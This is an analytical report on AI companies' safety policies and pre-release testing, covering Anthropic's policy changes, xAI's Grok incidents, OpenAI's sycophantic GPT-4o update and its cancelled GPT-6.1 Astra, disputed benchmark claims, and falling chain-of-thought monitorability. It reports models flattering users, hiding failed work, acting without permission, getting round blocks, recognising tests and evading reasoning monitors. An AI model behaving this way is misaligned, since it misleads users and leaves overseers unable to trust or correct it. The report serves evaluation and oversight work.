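In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained that the original plan didn't depend on ironclad commitments. He had hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat the companies' voluntary policies as a "floor" for regulation. In the comments, he wrote that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had discussed escape clauses in earlier writing. He also accepted that people had got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

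Several readers were angrier. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that such claims were probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic advised companies to set the expectation that missing a deadline in a responsible scaling policy would affect their ability to "continue training models and ship products on time". Anthropic's own 2023 policy allowed for changes, but the company expected most of them to be incremental. It described a "substantial loosening" only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Version 3 of the policy is a substantial loosening,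 and Anthropic didn't claim that there was an emergency.

Anthropic was therefore entitled to amend the policy, but it went back on what it had led people to expect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly says that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including its promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them.

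### Edits to version 3

Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026. It now says it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations in which it must delay. The statement makes its intentions clearer but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

The July revision also changed the "highly capable" threshold, on which both promises to delay depend. Anthropic specified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it by about as much, leaving the overall pace constant. Its explanation is coherent, because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But under this definition, a model could do much of the work of AI research without triggering either promise to delay.

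Anthropic also narrowed a reporting duty. In February it promised to publish a discussion of those risks within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The promise covered risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The July version covers only risks from misalignment or automated research, and only if they significantly exceed those of every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly.

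This has some logic, since outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access unless someone steals it. But an internal model with much greater biological abilities would no longer trigger a report. Under both texts, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and nobody outside the company would know if it delayed.

### xAI and the 50% rule

xAI's first draft framework, of February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. According to Gallagher, a more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. It already contained the 50% limit on a model's dishonesty rate in the MASK test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%.

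MASK compares a model's answer to a question asked neutrally with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. An answer that contradicts the model's neutral answer counts as a lie. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model with a dishonesty rate below 50% may still be honest less than half the time. The older Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

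xAI published the score in the model card but didn't directly acknowledge that it broke the rule. It argued that the result wasn't a serious concern, because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at skills that could be turned to harm. These may be fair reasons for thinking the model was safe, but the rule had no exception for coding models or weaker ones. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act by themselves, as coding agents do.

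A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but describes it as just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the dishonesty rate. The one-point margin means very little. On a 1,000-question test, for example, the standard error near 50% would be about 1.6 points, so 49% couldn't be reliably distinguished from 51%.

Neither score is good evidence about catastrophic risk. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly worry about a model that has its own goals and behaves well while its developers are watching. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions or role push it to. A model that was hiding its goals could pass easily, and it might also recognise the test. xAI acknowledges in its framework that a model may change its behaviour when it can tell it is being tested. The rule that Grok Code Fast 1 broke therefore did little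 to keep anyone safe, although xAI had chosen both the test and the threshold.

xAI could have fixed the rule when it revised the framework on December 30, 2025. It could have added an exception for coding models or chosen a better test. Instead it kept the same limit and repeated that it planned to add other thresholds. It also declared that the framework complies with SB 53, so another release like Grok Code Fast 1 would break a rule in a document that xAI now presents as meeting a legal requirement.

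### How to tell a revision from a retreat

Four questions help distinguish a justified revision from a retreat: when the company made the change, whether it openly recorded what it removed, what reason it gave, and whether the new rule could block a release. The table applies them to the cases above and to one from October 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

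| Change | Timing | Public record | Stated reason | Could the new rule block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests less often | After a missed deadline | Disclosed both the lapse and the change | Rushed tests were worse | Yes |
| Anthropic drops the promise to define ASL-4 first | 52 days before Opus 4 | In the policy's log but not the web summary | Abilities don't come in neat levels | Yes |
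| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | 8 days before Opus 4 | Logged, but called "minor" | Theft wasn't the main danger | Yes, but with a lower bar for security |
| Anthropic drops the promise to pause | Two weeks after a hard judgement on Opus 4.6 | Announced, but not itemised in the log | Rivals wouldn't pause | Only if it is well ahead or its rivals are all careful |
| xAI disregards its MASK limit | At launch | No change to the text | It was a coding model | The rule stayed the same and didn't block this one |

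Timing is the weakest of the four. Companies often learn what is wrong with their rules from a new model, so changes will tend to cluster around launches even when everyone is acting in good faith. A company that loosens a rule days before a launch could remove most of the suspicion by stating whether the model would have met the old rule, which Anthropic didn't do for Opus 4.

A lab's record of changes should make removals as easy to find as additions. Anthropic does this better than xAI, and its web page links to marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller updates. But for version 3, the largest change, Anthropic's log has only the
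description "comprehensive rewrite" and a reference to the company's announcement.

Anthropic says it will try not to make a safety goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This is a sensible standard for judging the reasons for any rule change, though Anthropic applies it only to its list of safety goals. The extended testing interval barely meets the standard, since Anthropic had just missed the shorter one, but the change could plausibly improve safety through better tests. Dropping the ASL-4 promise meets it more clearly. We can't judge the insider change without knowing whether Anthropic met the old requirement.

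The most important question about a new rule is whether it could block a release. An outsider can check by asking the company to describe a model it would have to hold back. After the March 2025 change, Anthropic could easily have answered that it would hold back a model that might give substantial help to a state's weapons programme until the stronger protections were ready. Under version 3, the answer also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful its competitors are. That makes version 3 a retreat, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

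## What do launch tests miss, and can they stop a release?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its testers felt uneasy about it, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 the company cancelled a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned launch because testers had found that it had become less honest about its own actions and too ready to act without permission.

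xAI's chatbot Grok did more obvious harm in the same period, and much less is public about how xAI tested it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

ChatGPT, which ran on GPT‑4o, had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The April update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

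*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, is OpenAI's fullest account of the mistake. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, or whether people like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

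Adding a reward signal reduces the influence of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64, although nobody decided to reward flattery. OpenAI believes something like this happened with the update. Its several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

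OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks:

| Check | What it looked for | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Skill at mathematics, coding and chat; personality; general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
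| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages flattery. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

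The user trial was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used as part of the model's training. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in such a trial. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial lacked the right signals. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident in the update.

The expert testers' warning was weaker than it sounds in hindsight, because they were mostly worried about the model's tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between a vague objection from a few specialists and favourable data from users, and it followed the user data, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

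OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't working as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the faulty model for up to five days.

### What OpenAI promised to change

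OpenAI's first explanation was brief and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin", but he welcomed OpenAI's later, longer explanation and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The longer explanation is unusually frank for a company document, and without it outsiders wouldn't know that OpenAI's own testers had noticed anything.

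OpenAI's most important promise after the April update was to treat deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact), unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The April update had done very well in A/B tests, which are a kind of user trial. Before this promise, only the safety tests were clearly able to stop a launch. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination, but had used them mainly to track progress.

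The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It wrote afterward that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and said it would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

These promises address a gap in OpenAI's formal safety rules. The Preparedness Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so a model could pass every test under it and still encourage someone to starve. OpenAI also publishes system cards only for "big new launches", and this was a routine update, about the fifth in a year, so checking whether the company had published a card on time would not have revealed this failure.

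OpenAI didn't say how strong an objection from its testers would have to be to stop a launch, or who would settle a disagreement between the testers and the product team. That makes its promise hard for outsiders to check unless the company blocks a launch.

### Has OpenAI given its testers enough time?

People had already complained that GPT-4o's testing was rushed. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week before the model's original launch that May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the company knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

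Less than two weeks before the sycophancy update, on April 11, 2025, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

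Automated tests can do in hours what used to take weeks, but they only detect problems someone has thought to test for. People exploring a model without a script are more likely to find an unexpected danger, and that takes time. It is harder to blame the flattery on haste, because OpenAI's account didn't mention a lack of time. With another month, the same four checks might well have given the same results. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering its testers.

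Information about testing times since then is patchy. SecureBio had about a week for its unfiltered tests of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. After its August warning about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it released the model 27 days later. These figures describe different kinds of testing, so they can't show a trend, but the Astra case suggests that by 2026 an alarming result could delay an OpenAI launch by weeks.

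### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies to users on X, Elon Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please". On July 9, xAI launched Grok 4 without having published a safety report for it.

xAI apologised on July 12 and explained what had gone wrong. It said that the fault lay in an update to the software that feeds posts to Grok, and was independent of the language model itself. For 16 hours, outdated instructions had told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. When a post was extremist, Grok copied its views. xAI removed the instructions and said it had redesigned the system.

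If this is right, tests of the underlying model would not have caught the problem, however good they were. The same model behaves very differently under different instructions, so a company has to repeat at least some tests whenever the instructions change. In this case, testers could have run a few hundred posts, including some from extremists, through the updated system, and the problem would probably have been obvious within an hour.

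xAI also had a recent warning. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review. Less than two months later, another change to Grok's instructions reached the public with worse results. Either the new review didn't cover this kind of change, or the reviewers approved it.

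Devin Kim, a former xAI employee, says he also warned the company. He worked on the team that refines Grok after its initial training, and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. In June 2026 he sued xAI in California. According to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026), Kim alleges that he told the company's leaders that weak safeguards could lead to discriminatory behaviour and the spread of information about weapons of mass destruction. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. He mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, whom he accuses of putting speed ahead of safety.

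These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not responded publicly when Mullick wrote. If a court accepts them, they would show that someone inside xAI had identified the general risk behind the July posts, but not that anyone had warned about the particular instructions that caused them.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. Some of the people in the photographs were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 seemed to show children.

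On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not protect the people shown in them. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, effectively confirming that Grok had been able to do so until then.

Within weeks, regulators opened investigations into X, starting with Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, on January 12 and followed by the European Commission on January 26. Opening an investigation shows only that a regulator thinks there is a case to examine, and neither step was a finding that X or xAI broke the law.

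New Mexico went further on December 1, 2026, when its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally. According to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram, 2026), the 83-page complaint alleges that Grok made child sexual abuse material, including images of real children living in the state. It describes a user replying to someone's photo of herself or her child with a request to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok then posting what looked like a real nude photograph, "no matter how young that individual is". The state also alleges that the companies ignored years of warnings, including some from their own staff. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

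The accusation about warnings matters a lot for judging xAI's release process, because this fault was so easy to find. Testers of the GPT-4o update could sense that something was wrong but couldn't identify it. Here, a tester only needed to upload a photograph and ask for a fake nude. If xAI tried that before release, it launched the feature knowing what would happen. If it didn't, it skipped one of the most obvious tests for an image editor, since fake nudes were already a well-known problem.

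xAI's safety framework would not have caught it either. Grok could meet both of its numerical limits, on dangerous science questions and on lying, while it undressed people in photographs. A framework for catastrophic risks needn't cover every kind of harm, but a company that publishes one still needs some other process that can stop a launch for ordinary reasons.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

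OpenAI had held back a model before. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch of a model whose weights anyone could download, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas". *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, explaining the delay by saying, "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI had been able to withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers, but it wouldn't be able to recall weights that people had downloaded. The company released the model in August.

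GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example, because OpenAI gave it up altogether. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for the Wall Street Journal, broke the news on September 28. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that it had got worse than its predecessor in two ways:

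- It was more deceptive. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done.
- It did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

Beaumont (2026) described the decision as a delay in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, but "cancelled" seems more accurate. OpenAI told the Journal it would work on the safety of later, more capable models instead, and the next Astra model it released was GPT-6.2.

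Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described the underlying problem as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Users want an agent that keeps trying when a password fails or a file is missing, but not one that looks for another password or reports success when it has given up. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that GPT-6.1 had become less lazy. OpenAI may therefore have caused the overreach by training the model to be persistent.

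OpenAI seems to have acted on its May 2025 promise that deception could block a launch. Deception blocked this one, and the company gave up a more capable product that was almost ready to sell.

OpenAI's rules may not fully explain the decision, though, because the company had other reasons to be cautious that week. It had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and had paused training of its most advanced models. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been awkward then, even if OpenAI's rules had allowed it.

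Customers would also have disliked GPT-6.1's faults. Pearl concluded that the model was simply "a faulty product", and gave OpenAI credit for not shipping it. The decision about the sycophantic GPT-4o was harder, because users in the trial preferred it and OpenAI would have had to overrule them to hold it back. Cancelling GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that is both unsafe and irritating, but it is weaker evidence that the company would now hold back an unsafe model that people enjoy.

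### How GPT-6.2 did on the same points

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Between those events, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI's published testing therefore covered both areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed by the time GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

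GPT-6.2 Astra seems to act without permission less often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra, in turn, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

The results on honesty are less encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two of them it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". The news site The New Stack reported that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that the headline leaves out what the model was compared with, and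 advises programmers to check the model's reports that it has finished.

This is close to the first of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. A model that doesn't mention the missing file is not being honest about what it did or didn't do. OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but developers who build the model into their own products would need to write similar instructions themselves.

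OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2 and not GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2's regression in honesty may have been smaller, and it improved on permission, whereas GPT-6.1 got worse on both. But the two decisions show that OpenAI weighs a decline in honesty against other factors rather than treating it as an automatic bar to release, and outsiders can't tell how large a decline would stop one.

The tests may also be getting less informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports more signs from the system card that the model can tell when OpenAI is testing it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that similar alignment scores "indicate we are losing ground". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour.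 Still, equal scores are less reassuring when the newer model is more likely to have recognised the test.

Pre-release testing did lead to one correction. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than before and adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem.

Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that reactions to the model were mostly negative. People found it highly intelligent but poor at working out what they wanted, and prone to doing more than they had asked. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had "more work ahead" on making its models pleasant to work with. These impressions were gathered by one critic and shouldn't outweigh measured results. But they concern the same behaviour on which OpenAI's tests had shown an improvement, so the simulated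 workplaces may miss something that happens in real ones.

### What lets a review block a launch

Finding a fault before launch only helps if the company has already decided that such a fault can block a release. OpenAI had deception tests in April 2025 but used them mostly to track trends, so a bad score would not necessarily have stopped a launch. OpenAI later said that deception could block a release, so its researchers could cite that rule when GPT-6.1 did badly on the tests.

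A numerical limit would make the rule clearer, but it isn't enough on its own. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 despite its own limit on dishonesty. Someone must also have the authority to stop a release, preferably someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch date. Jain's public role in the GPT-6.1 case suggests that OpenAI's safety staff had real influence over that decision, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if leadership had disagreed with them.

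The review also has to include at least one measure that training hasn't pushed the model to satisfy. The expert testers came closest to providing one for the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI should have given their unease more weight than the size of the group suggested. It could have delayed the update for a few days and asked them to find examples of what bothered them. Reading a few dozen conversations about personal problems would probably have revealed the flattery, and a short delay to a routine update would have done very little harm.

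Companies need to review changes to the product as well as new models. The GPT-4o update was a routine revision, the antisemitic posts came from a change to Grok's instructions, and the sexualised images came from an editing feature. A company that saves its serious testing for new flagship models would have missed all three. Companies can't run weeks of tests on every small change, but they can require every change to pass a short set of tests and add to that set after each failure.

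How much testing a change needs depends partly on whether the company can undo the damage. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and most users were probably no worse off. When damage can be undone like this, it is reasonable to release some changes to a small group and watch closely, as long as someone is looking for the right problems. That approach doesn't work for downloadable models, or for a tool that makes sexual images of real people. xAI could switch the feature off, but the people in the pictures could not get back every copy.

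## Which claims made at launch have been disputed?

Two disputes in 2025 concerned claims about capability. Meta advertised a ranking earned by a version of Llama 4 that it didn't release, and OpenAI announced a mathematics score for o3 that the released model fell far short of in outside tests. A dispute in September 2026 concerned safety. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks.

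Nobody has shown that either company invented a number. In each case the argument is over what the number described.

### How an accurate claim can mislead

A company can tune one version of a model for friendly conversation, test it, and release a different version. The reported score is then real, but it is for a version customers can't get.

A lab can also try many versions, or run the same test many times, and publish only the best result, which is the highest score for a capability claim or the lowest rate of misbehaviour for a safety claim. Part of that result is luck, which won't carry over to the next test.

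The test settings may also differ from the product's. A model can have more time to reason, better tools or different instructions, and its filters can be on or off. Turning the filters off is legitimate because it measures how the model itself behaves, but readers need to know. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) handles this well by stating in its abstract that the tests ran with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect performance in public use.

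Claims about testing mislead mostly by leaving things out. "We tested it before release" can mean that the lab ran only routine checks. OpenAI accurately described GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model", but users learned nothing from this about its test results.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. That score put it in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

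*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that LMArena users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the more helpful one. The votes determine each model's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. Anonymity stops voters from favouring a brand, but they can still favour a style, and the paper warned that developers might overfit their models to the formats popular on the site.

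People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it didn't write like the model on LMArena, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta had disclosed the difference only in a note to a chart, which described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. LMArena then added the version anyone could download, which ranked 32nd, below several models that were months older.

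Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had left to start his own company and had no reason to protect Meta, but his account fits what LMArena found.

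The note makes it hard to call Meta's claim false. The claim was still a bad guide for a developer choosing a model, because the version that ranked second wasn't available and the version developers could use ranked 32nd.

### Was the ranking itself biased?

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that LMArena let a small group of preferred developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4.

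The paper supported this with a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered their own private variants on the real site and found that a developer could gain from submitting several, even when the models were identical or nearly so. They called for a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

LMArena answered that the paper contained factual errors and questionable analysis. It said that any developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer hadn't been treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. It also rejected the simulation, arguing that choosing the best of several models that really differ in quality isn't a statistical bias.

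If a developer enters ten identical models and each gets 3,000 votes, each score will have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest will on average be about 10 points too high by chance. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above their average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise would produce. So LMArena is probably right that most of a 100-point gain would reflect real differences between the variants.

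But the variants may differ only in how well they suit LMArena's voters. A developer with 27 attempts can find out what those voters like in a way that a developer with one attempt can't. The paper is right that extra attempts give some companies an advantage, even if luck accounts for little of it.

LMArena's defence also depends on the published score belonging to the released model, and with Maverick it didn't.

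### o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI previewed o3 on December 20, 2024, and announced that it had scored just over 25% on these problems. No other model had passed 2% at the time. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test.

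Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, but did not accuse it of lying. Epoch also pointed out that the two tests used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in its own.

The change in the problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set kept all 180 problems, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 added problems, it would still have scored about 15%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model or the computation used, or from chance.

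There is good evidence that the model and the amount of computation both changed. OpenAI had said in December that the score came from an aggressive computation setting, and its chart also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch later measured. After the release, an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the production version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tried both versions on its test of abstract reasoning, said that the released o3 was a different model and that all its computation settings were smaller than the preview's. The preview had scored 75.7% on this test, or 87.5% with far more computation, and the released model scored 53% at its medium setting.

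OpenAI's December claim was therefore accurate about a system it never sold. OpenAI mentioned the computation involved when it made the claim, while Meta's headline claim included no comparable disclosure. But four months later OpenAI released a different model under the same name, and many people naturally assumed the old score still applied.

There was also a dispute about the test itself. Until the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch hadn't made it clear that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch apologised for not being more open, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the December score can be explained without assuming it did, since the extra computation accounts for a good deal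 of the result. Still, a company with access to a test's problems should disclose that when it announces its score.

### What changed in reporting afterwards

LMArena promised to update its policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible. Epoch had named the exact problem set behind its o3 score, so readers could see that the two tests didn't match. Epoch also began setting aside problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

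Companies now also disclose more about their settings. In the Astra system card, OpenAI gives the reasoning effort for most alignment tests and notes when it ran them without the usual safeguards. It also corrects for long answers, which helped Maverick. Graders of health advice tend to reward longer answers, so OpenAI publishes both the raw score on its professional health test, 68.2, and a score adjusted for length, 64.7. The older GPT-5.5 gave longer answers, so its score falls further, from 57.2 to 51.8.

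The 2025 disputes deserve at most part of the credit for this. Reasoning models come with several effort settings, so companies have to say which one they used for their scores to mean much. Even a detailed card can cover a different version of a model from the one customers are using, as with Gemini 3 Deep Think.

### Astra's behaviour and its monitors

In its launch summary for Astra, OpenAI made two claims that seem to conflict. It called the model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" but also wrote that the model's monitorability "has decreased". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. The monitors, often other AI models, review what an agent does and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works.

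OpenAI had a good deal of evidence for the first claim:

- When a second model had blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did.
- When a barrier such as an access-denied message stood in the way, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
- In simulated office work, with the instructions users get by default, Sol caused outcomes such as unauthorised transactions or data leaks in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%.
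- On 54,218 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff, Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34.

The coding result is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less of its misbehaviour, the monitor may have missed some of it. This problem should affect the other three results less, since a retried command or an unauthorised payment is visible in the model's actions.

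The second claim is OpenAI's admission that Astra's monitorability had fallen, and outsiders agreed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra more often produced short or nearly empty reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs. AISI's pre-launch review found that Astra could solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning, and had more control over what it did write there. Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider decline, in which many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

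The two claims are compatible. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) points out that a model can behave better in tests while becoming harder to observe. OpenAI used the better behaviour to justify releasing Astra even though it was harder to observe, writing that the model's greater respect for restrictions made the company confident in deploying it. That argument depends on how reliable the behavioural tests are, and a company is less able to confirm their results in ordinary use when the model is harder to observe.

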